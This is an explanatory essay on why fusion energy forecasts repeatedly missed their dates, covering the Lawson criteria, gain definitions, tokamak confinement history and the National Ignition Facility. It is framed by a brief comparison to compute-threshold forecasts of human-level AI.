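# Why fusion missed its forecasts, and whether AI forecasts share the flaw

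## What a threshold forecast is and how fusion's progress is measured

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the sun, and physicists in several countries have tried to generate electricity with it since the 1950s. They have improved their machines enormously but missed many of the dates they gave for a working plant, and no fusion plant sells electricity today. This record interests people who argue about artificial intelligence because some forecasts of human-level AI have the same form as the fusion forecasts that failed. A forecast about powered flight that came roughly true also had this form.

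A threshold forecast predicts that a capability will arrive soon after some measurable resource passes a stated level. In the flight version, somebody will build a flying machine within a few years of an engine matching the power-to-weight ratio of a bird's muscles. In the fusion version, power stations will follow soon after a machine gets more energy out of its fuel than it spends heating the fuel. In the AI version, once a training run uses about as much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) as a human brain does while growing up, only a few years of working out details remain before human-level AI. The flight and AI versions follow Kokotajlo's essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which attributes them to an imaginary optimist called Shorty.

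Such a forecast contains three separate claims, and any one of them can be false while the others hold:

- The resource will in fact reach the level.
- The level is enough, so that a working design exists at that point even if nobody has drawn it yet.
- The remaining work, finding the design and making it run, is short.

A forecaster can be right that a resource will grow but wrong about how much of it is needed, as happened early in fusion research. At a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Kim Budil, who directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, recalled a prediction by John Nuckolls, one of her predecessors. Using a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, Nuckolls estimated that about 1,000 joules of laser light would create the conditions for fusion in a small capsule of fuel. Livermore's Shiva laser delivered ten times that energy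 in 1977, according to the laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025). But the first shot to return more energy than the laser had put in came only in December 2022, and it took two million joules.

### Hot, dense and well insulated

Most fusion research uses two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. When their nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron and a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle. The alpha particle carries a fifth of the energy and the neutron carries the rest.

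Both fuel nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at high speed, which requires a high temperature. At such temperatures, electrons separate from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma. Density matters because it determines how often the nuclei collide, and doubling it quadruples the collision rate in each cubic metre. Insulation matters because the plasma constantly loses heat, and the fuel has to keep reacting long enough to return the energy used to heat it. The usual measure of insulation is the energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. A plasma with a confinement time of one second needs as much new heat every second as it holds to stay at the same temperature.

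A tokamak confines plasma with magnets. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and do not easily cross them, so a strong field that runs around a ring-shaped chamber keeps the plasma off the walls. Beams of fast atoms or radio waves heat the plasma from outside. The field also traps alpha particles, which are charged, so their energy stays in the plasma as heat. Neutrons have no charge and fly straight out to the wall, where a power plant would have to capture their energy. Tokamak plasma is far less dense than air. In its best shot of 1997, the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, held roughly a millionth as many nuclei per cubic metre as air holds molecules, with a confinement time of about half a second.

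Inertial fusion instead compresses the fuel and burns it in less than a ten-billionth of a second. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, 192 laser beams enter a gold-lined metal can about a centimetre long and heat its inner walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays strike a diamond capsule two millimetres across with a layer of frozen fuel inside. The capsule's outer surface blasts away, and the recoil drives the remaining shell inward at nearly 400 kilometres per second. This squeezes the fuel and heats a spot at its centre. If the spot gets hot enough, alpha particles from the first reactions heat the colder fuel around it and the burn spreads outward. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it together during the burn. Budil called this "hot and fast" fusion and the tokamak approach "low and slow".

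### The Lawson criteria

How hot, how dense and for how long? J. D. Lawson, at Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, worked this out in a 1955 report. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, rebuild his argument and extend it. It is a budget of heat. Take a cubic metre of plasma that contains *n* fuel nuclei at temperature *T*. (Physicists give *T* in kiloelectronvolts, or keV; one keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius.)

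Fusion releases power equal to n² × F, where F depends only on temperature and rises steeply over the relevant range. The neutrons escape, so only the alpha particles' share, 0.2 × n² × F, stays behind as heat. As they swerve past nuclei, electrons radiate X-rays with power n² × B, where B also depends only on temperature. Heat also leaks out at a rate of 3nT/τ, where 3nT is the stored heat and τ is the confinement time.

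If the insulation were perfect, the plasma would keep itself hot whenever 0.2 × n² × F was at least n² × B. Density cancels, so the condition depends only on the temperature *T*, which must be at least 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees. Below that, packing in more fuel doesn't help, because the radiation grows as fast as the heating.

Now let heat leak, and let the operators supply heat from outside. Write Q for the gain, meaning the fusion power divided by the outside heating that the fuel absorbs. The outside heating is then n²F/Q. In a steady plasma what comes in equals what goes out:

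n²F/Q + 0.2n²F = n²B + 3nT/τ

Dividing by n² and solving for density times confinement time gives

nτ = 3T / [(0.2 + 1/Q)F − B]

Everything on the right except the gain depends on temperature. Reaching a particular gain therefore requires two conditions, a suitable temperature and a large enough nτ at that temperature. The lowest nτ that gives a gain of 1 is 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre. For a plasma that needs no outside heating (1/Q = 0), the lowest is 1.6 × 10²⁰. Both minimums occur at about 26 keV. Because there are two conditions, Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, recommend the plural "Lawson criteria" over the more common singular.

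### The triple product and its limits

Multiplying nτ by temperature gives the triple product, nTτ, which fusion researchers use as a single score. It suits magnetic machines because nT is proportional to the plasma's pressure, which the magnets have to contain. A deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, usually rounded to 3 × 10²¹, to sustain its own heat. This minimum occurs at 14 keV. A gain of 1 needs 4.6 × 10²⁰. These figures assume a clean plasma with uniform temperature and density. Real plasmas contain impurities and are hottest in the middle, so their peak values have to be higher.

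Fusion has progressed greatly by this measure. The Soviet T-3 tokamak reached 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in the mid-1990s, about forty thousand times as much.

That second number is also an example of how the triple product can mislead. It is above the minimum needed for a gain of 1, yet TFTR's best scientific gain was 0.27. JET reached 0.64 with a triple product of less than 5 × 10²⁰. TFTR owed its record to a temperature of 43 keV, far above the 14 keV at which a given triple product produces the most gain.

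In the formula, density and confinement time appear only as a product, so a machine with half the density and twice the confinement time has the same gain. Temperature also appears in F and B, and no increase in density or confinement time can make up for the wrong temperature. According to *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023), self-heating in a laser-driven capsule rises with the 3.6th power of temperature, so halving the temperature cuts the heating about twelvefold.

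Wurzel and Hsu therefore advise readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim. In one of their examples, the error runs in the opposite direction from TFTR's. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, passed 10²¹, level with the line for tokamak breakeven on a chart of records, but its plasma was at 2.6 keV and the line assumes about 20. In laser fusion, the triple product stops being a valid measure of progress once a capsule ignites, because a stronger burn blows the fuel apart sooner and shortens the confinement time. The best shots at the National Ignition Facility have lower triple products than some worse ones.

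### What counts as breakeven

Gain is fusion energy divided by input energy, but people define the input differently. Scientific gain, the figure most announcements report, is fusion energy divided by the heating energy that reaches the plasma or, in laser fusion, the target. Scientific breakeven is a scientific gain of 1.

Ignition has two meanings, which has caused much confusion. Plasma physicists use it for the point at which self-heating exceeds all energy losses, causing a runaway rise in temperature. A 1997 review by the US National Academies defined it for laser fusion as producing more fusion energy than the laser delivers. A shot at the National Ignition Facility in August 2021 met the physicists' definition but not the Academies', because its scientific gain, the ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, was only 0.72.

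In laser fusion, scientific breakeven and ignition occur close together because well under 1% of the laser's energy ends up as heat in the fuel's central hot spot, and only a burn that spreads through the fuel can make up for the loss. A tokamak plasma absorbs around 90% of the heating power supplied to it, so it can pass scientific breakeven, and perhaps even drive a power plant, without igniting.

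Neither test counts the electricity the machine draws. Wall-plug gain does, by dividing the fusion energy by the electrical energy that powers the lasers or the heaters and magnets. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, for a wall-plug gain of 1.

Even that would not be a power station. A station turns roughly 40 percent of its heat into electricity, uses some of that electricity to run its own equipment and sells the rest. By Wurzel and Hsu's formula, a plant whose lasers convert a tenth of their electricity into light needs a scientific gain of 24 just to run itself. They suggest a gain of about 100 for a plant worth building, or about 20 for a magnetic machine, whose heating systems waste less. They also treat a plant's cost and public acceptance as separate requirements, each as important as gain.

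The shot of December 5, 2022 shows how far apart these measures can be. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) reports that the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules of ultraviolet light to the target and the fuel released 3.1 megajoules. That is a scientific gain of 1.5, the first above 1 in any laboratory. But the lasers needed about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022), so the gain relative to the electricity used was about 0.01.

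Measuring the gain against a smaller energy input makes it larger. Kritcher puts the energy that the capsule absorbed at 150 to 250 kilojoules, for a gain of about 12, and the energy of the inward-moving fuel at 10 to 15 kilojoules, for a gain of more than 250. All four figures are correct for the same shot.

A more efficient laser would close part of the gap. The facility's lasers, built for weapons research rather than efficiency, turned less than one percent of their electricity into light. At the ten percent that Wurzel and Hsu assume for a power plant, the same shot would have needed about 20 megajoules of electricity and its wall-plug gain would have been 0.15. The rest has to come from a higher capsule yield, which depends on more than laser energy. In September 2022 the same design had yielded only 1.2 megajoules, largely because the fuel imploded into a flattened shape. Correcting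 the symmetry raised the yield about two and a half times with the same 2.05 megajoules of laser energy.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that the record, set in April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. That is a scientific gain of 4.13, but the fusion energy was roughly three percent of the 300 megajoules of electricity the laser used.

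## What fusion forecasters promised and what happened

Governments, laboratories and, more recently, companies raising money have predicted dates for fusion milestones. The table compares nine of their forecasts with events up to December 2026.

| Forecast and date | Resource or parameter aimed at | Reached? | Did the capability follow? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s: breakeven in three large tokamaks (TFTR in the US, JET in Europe, JT-60 in Japan) | Scientific gain of about 1 | No. TFTR reached 0.27 and JET 0.64; JT-60 never used tritium | No | All three have closed, and no tokamak has reached a gain of 1 |
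| 1976: US government plan for a demonstration reactor in 1998 (range 1993 to 2005) | Breakeven in TFTR, then a lasting burn in larger test reactors | No | No | No country has a demonstration reactor |
| 1980: Act of Congress, demonstration plant around 2000 | An engineering test machine by 1990 | No | No | Nobody ever carried out the act |
| 1990: US advisory panel, demonstration plant in 2025 | Ignition in a new compact tokamak | No | No | The date has passed without a plant |
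| National Ignition Facility: ignition by September 2012 | Scientific gain above 1 | Yes, in December 2022 | No power plant | Record gain of 4.13, with about 35 times as much electricity going in as fusion energy coming out |
| 2006: ITER, an international tokamak, starts up in 2016 | Scientific gain of 10 | Not yet | Not yet | Under construction in France, with tritium due in 2039 |
| 2018: Commonwealth Fusion Systems completes its SPARC tokamak in 2025 | Scientific gain above 1 | Not yet | Not yet | About 80% complete in August |
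| 2021: Helion's Polaris prototype makes net electricity in 2024 | More electricity out than in | Not shown | No | Goal reworded to "demonstrating electricity from fusion" |
| 2023: Helion's first power plant supplies Microsoft in 2028 | 50 megawatts of electricity | Not yet due | Not yet due | Full power now due by the end of 2030 |

Seven of the nine forecasts missed their dates and remain unfulfilled. The National Ignition Facility met its goal ten years late. The last forecast, Helion's, is not yet due, but the company has already pushed back its date for full power.

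Planners who still gave a date for a demonstration reactor tended to put it further off. In 1976 US planners expected one in 22 years, and in 1990 they expected one in 35. In 2003 the Energy Department's fusion advisers again put it about 35 years away. These are prominent forecasts, though, and people remember a power station that was never built better than a magnet that worked on schedule.

### American plans for a demonstration reactor

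The most detailed early forecast is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976), a plan from the Energy Research and Development Administration, which soon became part of the US Department of Energy. The planners wanted a reactor that would show electricity companies that fusion could be safe, reliable and competitive on price. They estimated that reaching this goal would cost roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

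The planners expected to build four major tokamaks: TFTR, then a prototype that might test ignition, then an experimental power reactor, and finally the demonstration plant. They also kept funding other magnetic designs so that they could switch if one overtook the tokamak.

The 1998 date came from one of five spending paths. The planners warned that if Washington spent only enough to keep research going, a practical system "might never be built". Moderate growth would produce a demonstration reactor early in the twenty-first century. The third path, which they called aggressive and used as their reference case, would produce one in 1998. An accelerated programme would do so in the early to mid-1990s, and an all-out effort in about 1990. They also noted that the dates changed substantially depending on how optimistic they were about the technical work, and that the country could have a reactor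 earlier for the same money if it accepted more risk by starting each machine with less evidence from the previous one.

The forecast was therefore conditional on funding, and the country did not fund the reference path. This makes the 1998 date harder to judge, but the plan's first step, TFTR, was built and still fell well short of breakeven.

Congress wrote the plan's ambition into law in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on October 7, 1980. The act called for an engineering test machine by 1990 and a demonstration plant around the turn of the century. Ronald Reagan took office three months later and proclaimed the energy crisis over. The act was never implemented, according to Stephen Dean's 2002 history, *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*. Dean is not a neutral source, since he chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and later ran a foundation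 that promotes fusion.

In 1990 a panel under H. Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, told the Energy Secretary to aim for a demonstration plant in 2025. The panel assumed that construction of a Compact Ignition Tokamak would go ahead in the early 1990s and that the fusion budget would nearly double by 1996, but neither happened.

After that, official plans stopped giving dates for a while. When Congress cut the budget in 1996, the department's advisers described a restructured programme with no target date for a demonstration plant. Magnetic and laser researchers later drew up a joint roadmap, again without a timetable. In 1999 an Energy Department task force concluded that the central scientific question, whether a fusion reaction with enough gain to be commercially attractive could be sustained and controlled, "can and will be solved". It said the timing would depend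 on creativity, management, money and international cooperation, so there was no date by which the forecast could be shown to be wrong.

### Breakeven in the large tokamaks

The breakeven forecasts are easier to judge because the machines were built. Projects to build TFTR, JET and JT-60 all began during the energy crisis of the mid-1970s. TFTR started up in 1982 but did not burn an equal mix of deuterium and tritium until 1993. Neither TFTR nor JET ever reached a gain of 1, though JET came closer, in 1997.

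JT-60 ran without tritium, so its researchers could only estimate how it would have performed with deuterium-tritium fuel. From the temperature, density and confinement they measured in their best deuterium plasma, they calculated that the gain would have been 1.25. The inference is reasonable, but no tokamak has reached that gain.

By 2002 the goal had become looser. Dean wrote that year that all three machines had reached plasma conditions "approximating" breakeven. The word is generous for JET and hard to defend for TFTR, which produced about a quarter as much fusion power as was used to heat its plasma.

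JET later set records for the fusion energy released in one shot, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023. The 2023 shot released eight times as much as the National Ignition Facility's best, but it took nearly 190 megajoules of heating, for a gain of 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu explain that these campaigns prepared for ITER and concentrated on long pulses, so the lower gain does not mean that JET had got worse. The tokamak record for gain still dates from 1997, and TFTR's triple-product record from 1996.

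Before then, progress was extremely fast. The triple product rose forty-thousand-fold from the Soviet T-3 to TFTR, doubling every 21 months on average for 27 years. Dean says laboratory fusion power grew 100-million-fold between 1975 and 1995, to more than ten million watts. During those years, the target date for the American demonstration reactor slipped from 1998 to 2025 and was then dropped.

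Extending the triple-product trend from 1996 would have led to the prediction that a tokamak would reach the minimum for a self-sustaining burn by about 2000, because the triple product needed less than two more doublings. Thirty years after 1996, no one has built and run a machine that could reach that minimum.

### ITER

ITER is the main public project meant to close that gap. Its design began after the 1985 summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. It aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. It has no equipment for generating electricity, so a later plant would have to do that.

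The partners were unable to move from design to construction in the 1990s. The United States withdrew in 1998 on orders from Congress, though it later rejoined. The remaining partners hoped to choose a site by the end of 2002. The partners settled on Cadarache in southern France in 2005 and signed the founding agreement the next year, with the first plasma due in 2016.

A new schedule in 2010 moved first plasma to 2019 and set the start of tritium operation, which ITER needs to reach its target gain, for 2027. In 2016 ITER's managers changed the two dates to 2025 and 2035, which were still official when Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* compared ITER with its new private rivals. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034 and tritium operation in 2039.

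Forecasts put tritium operation 17 years away in 2010, 19 in 2016 and 15 in 2024, so the expected wait shrank by only two years over 14 years.

The slip in the start date from 2025 to 2034 overstates the latest delay a little, because the 2025 event would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine. The managers plan to begin real experiments in 2034, with more of the equipment in place. The four-year slip in tritium operation is the better measure of the delay.

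### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility's forecast came true, but late. Livermore finished the laser in 2009, and the government gave the ignition campaign until September 30, 2012. Simulations had predicted success, but the capsules did not implode as simulated, so the campaign ended with shots that released a few thousand joules of fusion energy from well over a million joules of laser light.

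Nine years passed before a shot came close to breakeven, in August 2021, and the shot of December 2022 passed it. By May 2024 Livermore had announced four more shots with a gain above 1, the best at about 2.4. Wurzel and Hsu count eight such shots by the time of the April 2025 record, which still stands. The record gain almost tripled within two and a half years of breakeven, which had seemed out of reach for a decade.

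This is the best evidence in fusion's record for a real threshold, because modest improvements brought large returns once the fuel's own heat began to spread the burn. But the threshold was for a burning capsule, and a power plant is still far away. In 1998 the leaders of US laser fusion proposed deciding in about 2011 whether to build a $2 billion test facility, and in about 2023 whether to build a demonstration plant for about $3 billion. They did not get the money for that timetable. In 2023 the laser had only just passed breakeven in single shots, and a plant would need several such shots a second.

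The builders of this weapons-research machine never promised that ignition would bring electricity soon, so it would be unfair to count the missing power plant as one of their failed forecasts. Still, anyone who expected power stations to follow breakeven has now waited four years without seeing one.

### SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, is trying to reach breakeven with a tokamak called SPARC. SPARC's magnets use superconductors that carry current without resistance at higher temperatures and in stronger magnetic fields than older ones can. A stronger field can hold plasma at higher pressure, which the company says allows SPARC to be a tenth of ITER's size.

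Commonwealth Fusion Systems originally planned to complete SPARC in 2025 and hoped to pass breakeven (a gain of 1) by the middle of the decade. According to the encyclopedia article *SPARC (tokamak)*, it later moved the start of operations to 2026 and passing breakeven to 2027. In August 2026 its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion* gives early to mid 2027 as the end of construction.

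SPARC's operators plan to begin with a low-power first plasma and work up through stronger pulses. If construction runs to the middle of 2027, they will have only about six months to reach breakeven that year. In a company article from the same month, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) writes that SPARC will start "in coming months", which fits the construction date only if those months run into 2027.

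The company has a better case than most of its predecessors. A large prototype of its main magnet worked in 2021, and a prototype of its pulsed magnets worked in 2024. SPARC needs 18 of the main magnets, and by August 2026 engineers had tested 13 and found them nearly identical. Shankland also quotes the company's chief scientist as saying that outside plasma physicists doubted only the magnets. The design aims for a gain above 10, so the machine could fall far short and still pass 1. It could do so with the magnets at full strength and a fairly calm plasma, or with a weaker field and a plasma that holds its heat better at the edge.

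This is the company's own account, and the National Ignition Facility's builders also had simulations that supported their forecast in 2012. But SPARC is a type of machine that physicists have run for decades, and a breakeven shot in 2027 would be only about two years late.

The target date for a working plant has hardly moved. At the launch in March 2018, the goal was a working pilot plant within 15 years, or by 2033, according to MIT News' *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*. The company now plans a plant of about 400 megawatts, called ARC, in Chesterfield County, Virginia. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives the early 2030s as the date for delivering power, although Mumgaard promises only "in the 2030s" in the same article.

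The time between SPARC and ARC has shrunk because SPARC's schedule has slipped while ARC's has not. The 2018 plan left up to eight years between finishing SPARC and running a pilot plant. The present dates leave perhaps four to six years, in which the company must learn from SPARC, finish designing ARC and build it. The company has raised $4 billion, about 30 percent of all the capital invested in the fusion industry.

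### Helion

Helion, a company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the most aggressive dates. In 2021 it predicted that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a commercial plant, now called Orion, by 2028. Most other developers aim for the 2030s at the earliest.

Both goals changed in 2026, as *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) documented from the company's website and its executives' statements. Polaris's goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Net electricity requires a machine to generate more than it consumes, but any machine that turns a little fusion energy into current meets the new goal. Helion said the old term had no clear definition in the industry and "created more confusion than clarity". This explanation is weak because, although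 fusion companies do use "gain" in several confusing ways, net electricity is one of the plainer terms in the field.

Orion's date changed more subtly. As recently as December 2025, Helion promised on its website at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up period, and it predicted electricity by 2028. The company now says on the site that Orion will begin "initial operations" in 2028, but doesn't define the phrase. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach full operation at 50 megawatts that year. She said the Microsoft contract requires Helion to connect the plant to the grid and start operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether this includes supplying any electricity, so Helion might satisfy the contract before it delivers what most readers of the 2023 announcement expected. By November 2026, the company's target for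 full power was the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

Some physicists doubt that Helion's design can work at all. Most fusion plants would use heat to make steam and drive a turbine. Helion instead squeezes a plasma with a magnetic field. When the plasma expands again, it pushes back against the field and drives a current in the surrounding coils. The machine can recover much of the energy used in the squeeze this way, so it can work with a small gain if the recovery is very efficient.

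The fusion energy needed to break even depends heavily on that efficiency. As a simplified example, suppose each pulse takes 100 units of electricity, all of it goes into the field and plasma, and the machine recovers a fraction r of the energy there, including the fusion energy F. It breaks even when r × (100 + F) = 100. The fusion reactions then need to add about 5 units at 95 percent recovery and 25 units at 80 percent.

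Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, argued in a 2026 paper that a reactor like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he says he is on the pessimistic side about any fusion company's reactor producing electricity. In a second paper, the German plasma physicist Karl Lackner disputed the assumption that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Cooler electrons would help a great deal because they radiate less energy. But nuclei and electrons keep colliding and sharing heat, so Lackner concluded that the temperature difference probably won't last in a power plant.

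Helion replied on its website that its design recovers electrical energy much more efficiently than historical estimates suggest. It also argued that each pulse is short enough to produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool. Measurements on Polaris of the recovery efficiency and the two temperatures during a pulse could test both claims. Helion could answer Nicolas directly by publishing figures for the electricity going in and coming out, but it shares much less about its research than competitors such as Commonwealth.

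## The physics explanation: larger machines behaved in new ways

Physicists have known since Lawson's 1955 report how hot, dense and well insulated fusion fuel has to be, and his conditions still stand. To forecast a date from these conditions, they also had to predict how well an unbuilt machine would hold its heat, or how evenly it would compress a fuel capsule, using evidence only from smaller and cooler machines. According to the physics explanation, fusion missed its forecast dates because plasma behaved differently in the large machines, so the formulas and computer codes that had fitted the small ones stopped working.

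The explanation is strongest where the forecasters were careful. The designers of the large tokamaks relied on the best confinement data of the 1970s, and the National Ignition Facility's builders had codes that drew on measurements from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. Both groups were badly wrong at first, but they ended up close to their goals or past them, in ways they had not planned.

### The leap to TFTR

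Meade, in *TFTR Twenty Year Perspective*, sets the machine's goals beside the results of a small tokamak, the Adiabatic Toroidal Compressor, in 1974.

| | Small tokamak, 1974 | TFTR's goal | Increase (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current (million amperes) | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| External heating (megawatts) | 0.2 | 30 | 100 |
| Temperature (keV) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Triple product (keV seconds per cubic metre) | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | 1,000 |
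| Fusion power | 0.1 watts | 10 megawatts | 100 million |
| Gain | 0.0000003 | about 1 | 1 million |

Part of the millionfold increase in gain came simply from changing the fuel. The 1974 machine ran on deuterium alone. *Achieving 10MW Fusion Power in TFTR* (Bell, 2014) reports simulations in which a TFTR plasma with equal parts of deuterium and tritium produced about 160 times the fusion power of a pure deuterium one. That accounts for roughly two of the six factors of ten. The rest depended on the plasma itself, above all on its confinement time.

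Physicists had already changed their minds about confinement several times. In the early 1960s they expected it to worsen sharply as a plasma got hotter, and by the end of the decade they expected it to improve slightly. TFTR's proposers used a theory of turbulence that again predicted confinement would worsen sharply with temperature. They dropped the theory after 1978, when beams of fast atoms heated the fuel nuclei in PLT, another Princeton tokamak, to more than 5 keV and the plasma lost less heat than theorists had feared.

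### Why more heating did not help

A tokamak drives a large electric current through its plasma. The current heats the plasma and creates part of the magnetic field that confines it. Most evidence on confinement in the 1970s came from plasmas heated this way. Their confinement time rose in proportion to density, a pattern called Alcator scaling after a tokamak at MIT. Both quantities appear in the triple product, so doubling the density should have quadrupled the triple product. Wagner recounts in *The history of research into improved confinement regimes* (2017) that JET's planners based its objectives on this scaling.

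The large tokamaks needed beams because the current cannot heat the plasma to fusion temperatures by itself. As the plasma gets hotter, its electrical resistance falls and it takes up less heat from the current. When cleaner walls allowed operators to run at higher densities, the confinement time stopped rising and eventually fell. When they turned up the beams, it fell much further. At a 1984 conference in Aachen, Robert Goldston, who had presented the encouraging PLT results six years earlier, compared data from many machines and showed that confinement time fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the heating power. Physicists nicknamed this the "Goldston catastrophe". EUROfusion, the European fusion research consortium, compares the effect to heating a room vigorously while opening the windows.

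It takes only a few lines of algebra to see why they were alarmed. Bell gives the pattern as confinement time τ proportional to plasma current *I* divided by the square root of heating power *P*. With *c* as a constant for a given machine,

τ = c × I / √P

In a steady plasma the heat stored, *W*, is the heating power times the confinement time:

W = P × τ = c × I × √P

Density times temperature is proportional to the stored heat divided by the plasma's volume, *V*. The triple product is therefore proportional to

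(W / V) × τ = c² × I² / V

The heating power cancels out of the triple product. If the operators quadruple the heating, the plasma holds twice as much heat for half as long. Extra power can still bring the plasma to a better temperature.

Only the current and the machine itself are left to improve. *Results from Deuterium-Tritium Tokamak Confinement Experiments* (Hawryluk, 1997) gives a fuller formula that physicists fitted to data from tokamaks around the world. It contains the same square root of power, so the heating cancels again. If engineers double every dimension of a tokamak but keep the current, field, density and heating the same, the confinement time becomes 2.8 times as long. The triple product varies as the square of the confinement time divided by the volume. Both the square and the volume grow eightfold, so the triple product does not change. By this formula, a larger tokamak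 does better only because it can carry more current. Doubling the current multiplies the triple product by about 3.2.

This made fusion look much more expensive. According to Meade, a tokamak needs about 3 million amperes just to confine its fast alpha particles. The ITER design of the 1990s called for 21 million, which he attributes to poor confinement. The formula projected less than one megawatt of fusion power for TFTR, JET and JT-60, a tenth of the figure in the table above. TFTR's first experiments with beam heating, in 1985, "confirmed fears", according to Bell.

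Turbulence was the cause. By 1980 theorists had a good theory of the heat that escapes when particles in a tokamak collide and knock each other across the magnetic field. In low-density plasmas without beam heating, the fuel nuclei lost heat at close to the rate this theory predicted. But when the temperature drops too steeply from the centre of the plasma to its edge, eddies form and carry heat outward, and the loss rises quickly if the drop gets any steeper. Heating the plasma beyond that point mostly strengthens the eddies. Operators had seen little sign of this in small machines because they could not heat the plasmas strongly enough.

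### The high-confinement mode

By the time Goldston spoke in Aachen, researchers had accidentally found a partial remedy. Friedrich Wagner was in charge of beam-heating experiments at ASDEX, a tokamak at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Garching, near Munich. The tokamak's beam power had just increased from 1.2 to 3 megawatts. On February 4, 1982, during a routine series of shots, the plasma suddenly became denser and began to hold both particles and heat better, although nobody had changed the heating. The jump could take as little as a ten-thousandth of a second, and it happened only above a certain heating power.

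Many colleagues thought Wagner's team had made a measurement error. At a conference in Baltimore that autumn, they questioned him for an hour in a special evening session and came away convinced. Other tokamaks, including JET in 1985, soon reproduced the state. Physicists call it the high-confinement mode, or H-mode, and the ordinary state the low-confinement mode.

In the high-confinement mode, a thin insulating layer forms at the plasma's edge, with a temperature difference of several million degrees across it. Neighbouring layers of plasma there flow at different speeds and tear turbulent eddies apart. Because turbulence limits how steeply the temperature can rise towards the centre, a hotter edge also makes the centre hotter.

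A plasma in this state keeps its heat about twice as long. By the algebra above, that also doubles the stored heat, so the triple product quadruples at the same current and heating. But the favourable trend of the 1970s did not return. Hawryluk notes that confinement in the high-confinement mode still worsens as heating power rises, so extra heating still doesn't raise the triple product.

No one had predicted the new state. Forty years after its discovery, EUROfusion reported that no computer model could yet derive the change between modes from the underlying physics. Elisabeth Wolfrum, who studies it at Garching, says the discovery "made ITER possible in the first place".

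TFTR got around the problem in another way. In 1986 a team under Jim Strachan spent days scrubbing hydrogen out of the graphite surface that bounded the plasma, so that less cold gas leaked back in during a shot. With the same current, field and beam power, the triple product rose 28-fold, though the empirical formula predicted no such increase. These "supershots" were laborious because the graphite had to be cleaned repeatedly. But they allowed TFTR to reach a peak of 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, when it had been projected to produce less than one.

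Wagner makes a similar point about JET, which achieved its best gain in the high-confinement mode. He writes that its planners had expected a gain short of 1 and that the machine met its goal "along a totally different confinement route". Counting a gain of 0.64 as meeting that goal is generous, but he is right about the route.

The behaviour of plasma explains only part of the delay. TFTR's record triple product was about 80 percent of the goal in Meade's table, so that forecast was nearly right, although the reasoning behind it was wrong. TFTR's gain fell short mainly because its plasma was too hot. Its confinement crisis was over within about a year, between the heating experiments of 1985 and the supershots of 1986, but seven more years passed before TFTR ran on a full mix of deuterium and tritium. Bell says that earlier plans for tritium were delayed and then abandoned after budget cuts.

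### Bursts, disruptions and self-heating

Better confinement also caused repeated bursts of heat and particles. In the high-confinement mode, pressure builds up behind the insulating layer until the plasma's edge becomes unstable and releases a burst, and then the pressure builds up again. The wall of ASDEX Upgrade, the successor to ASDEX, can withstand these bursts. Wolfrum expects them to be 10 to 15 times as energetic in ITER, which would be enough to melt the wall.

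Simply stopping the bursts doesn't work either. When the ASDEX team suppressed them, the plasma kept its impurities as well as its heat, and the impurities radiated away increasing amounts of energy. One remedy is to distort the magnetic field slightly, which can eliminate the bursts but shortens the confinement time by 10 to 20 percent. Another is to reshape the plasma and add extra gas at its edge, so that it gives off thousands of small, harmless bursts per second. JET's highest-performing plasmas had no bursts, but larger instabilities ended the high-performance phase, and the plasma generally did not return to it.

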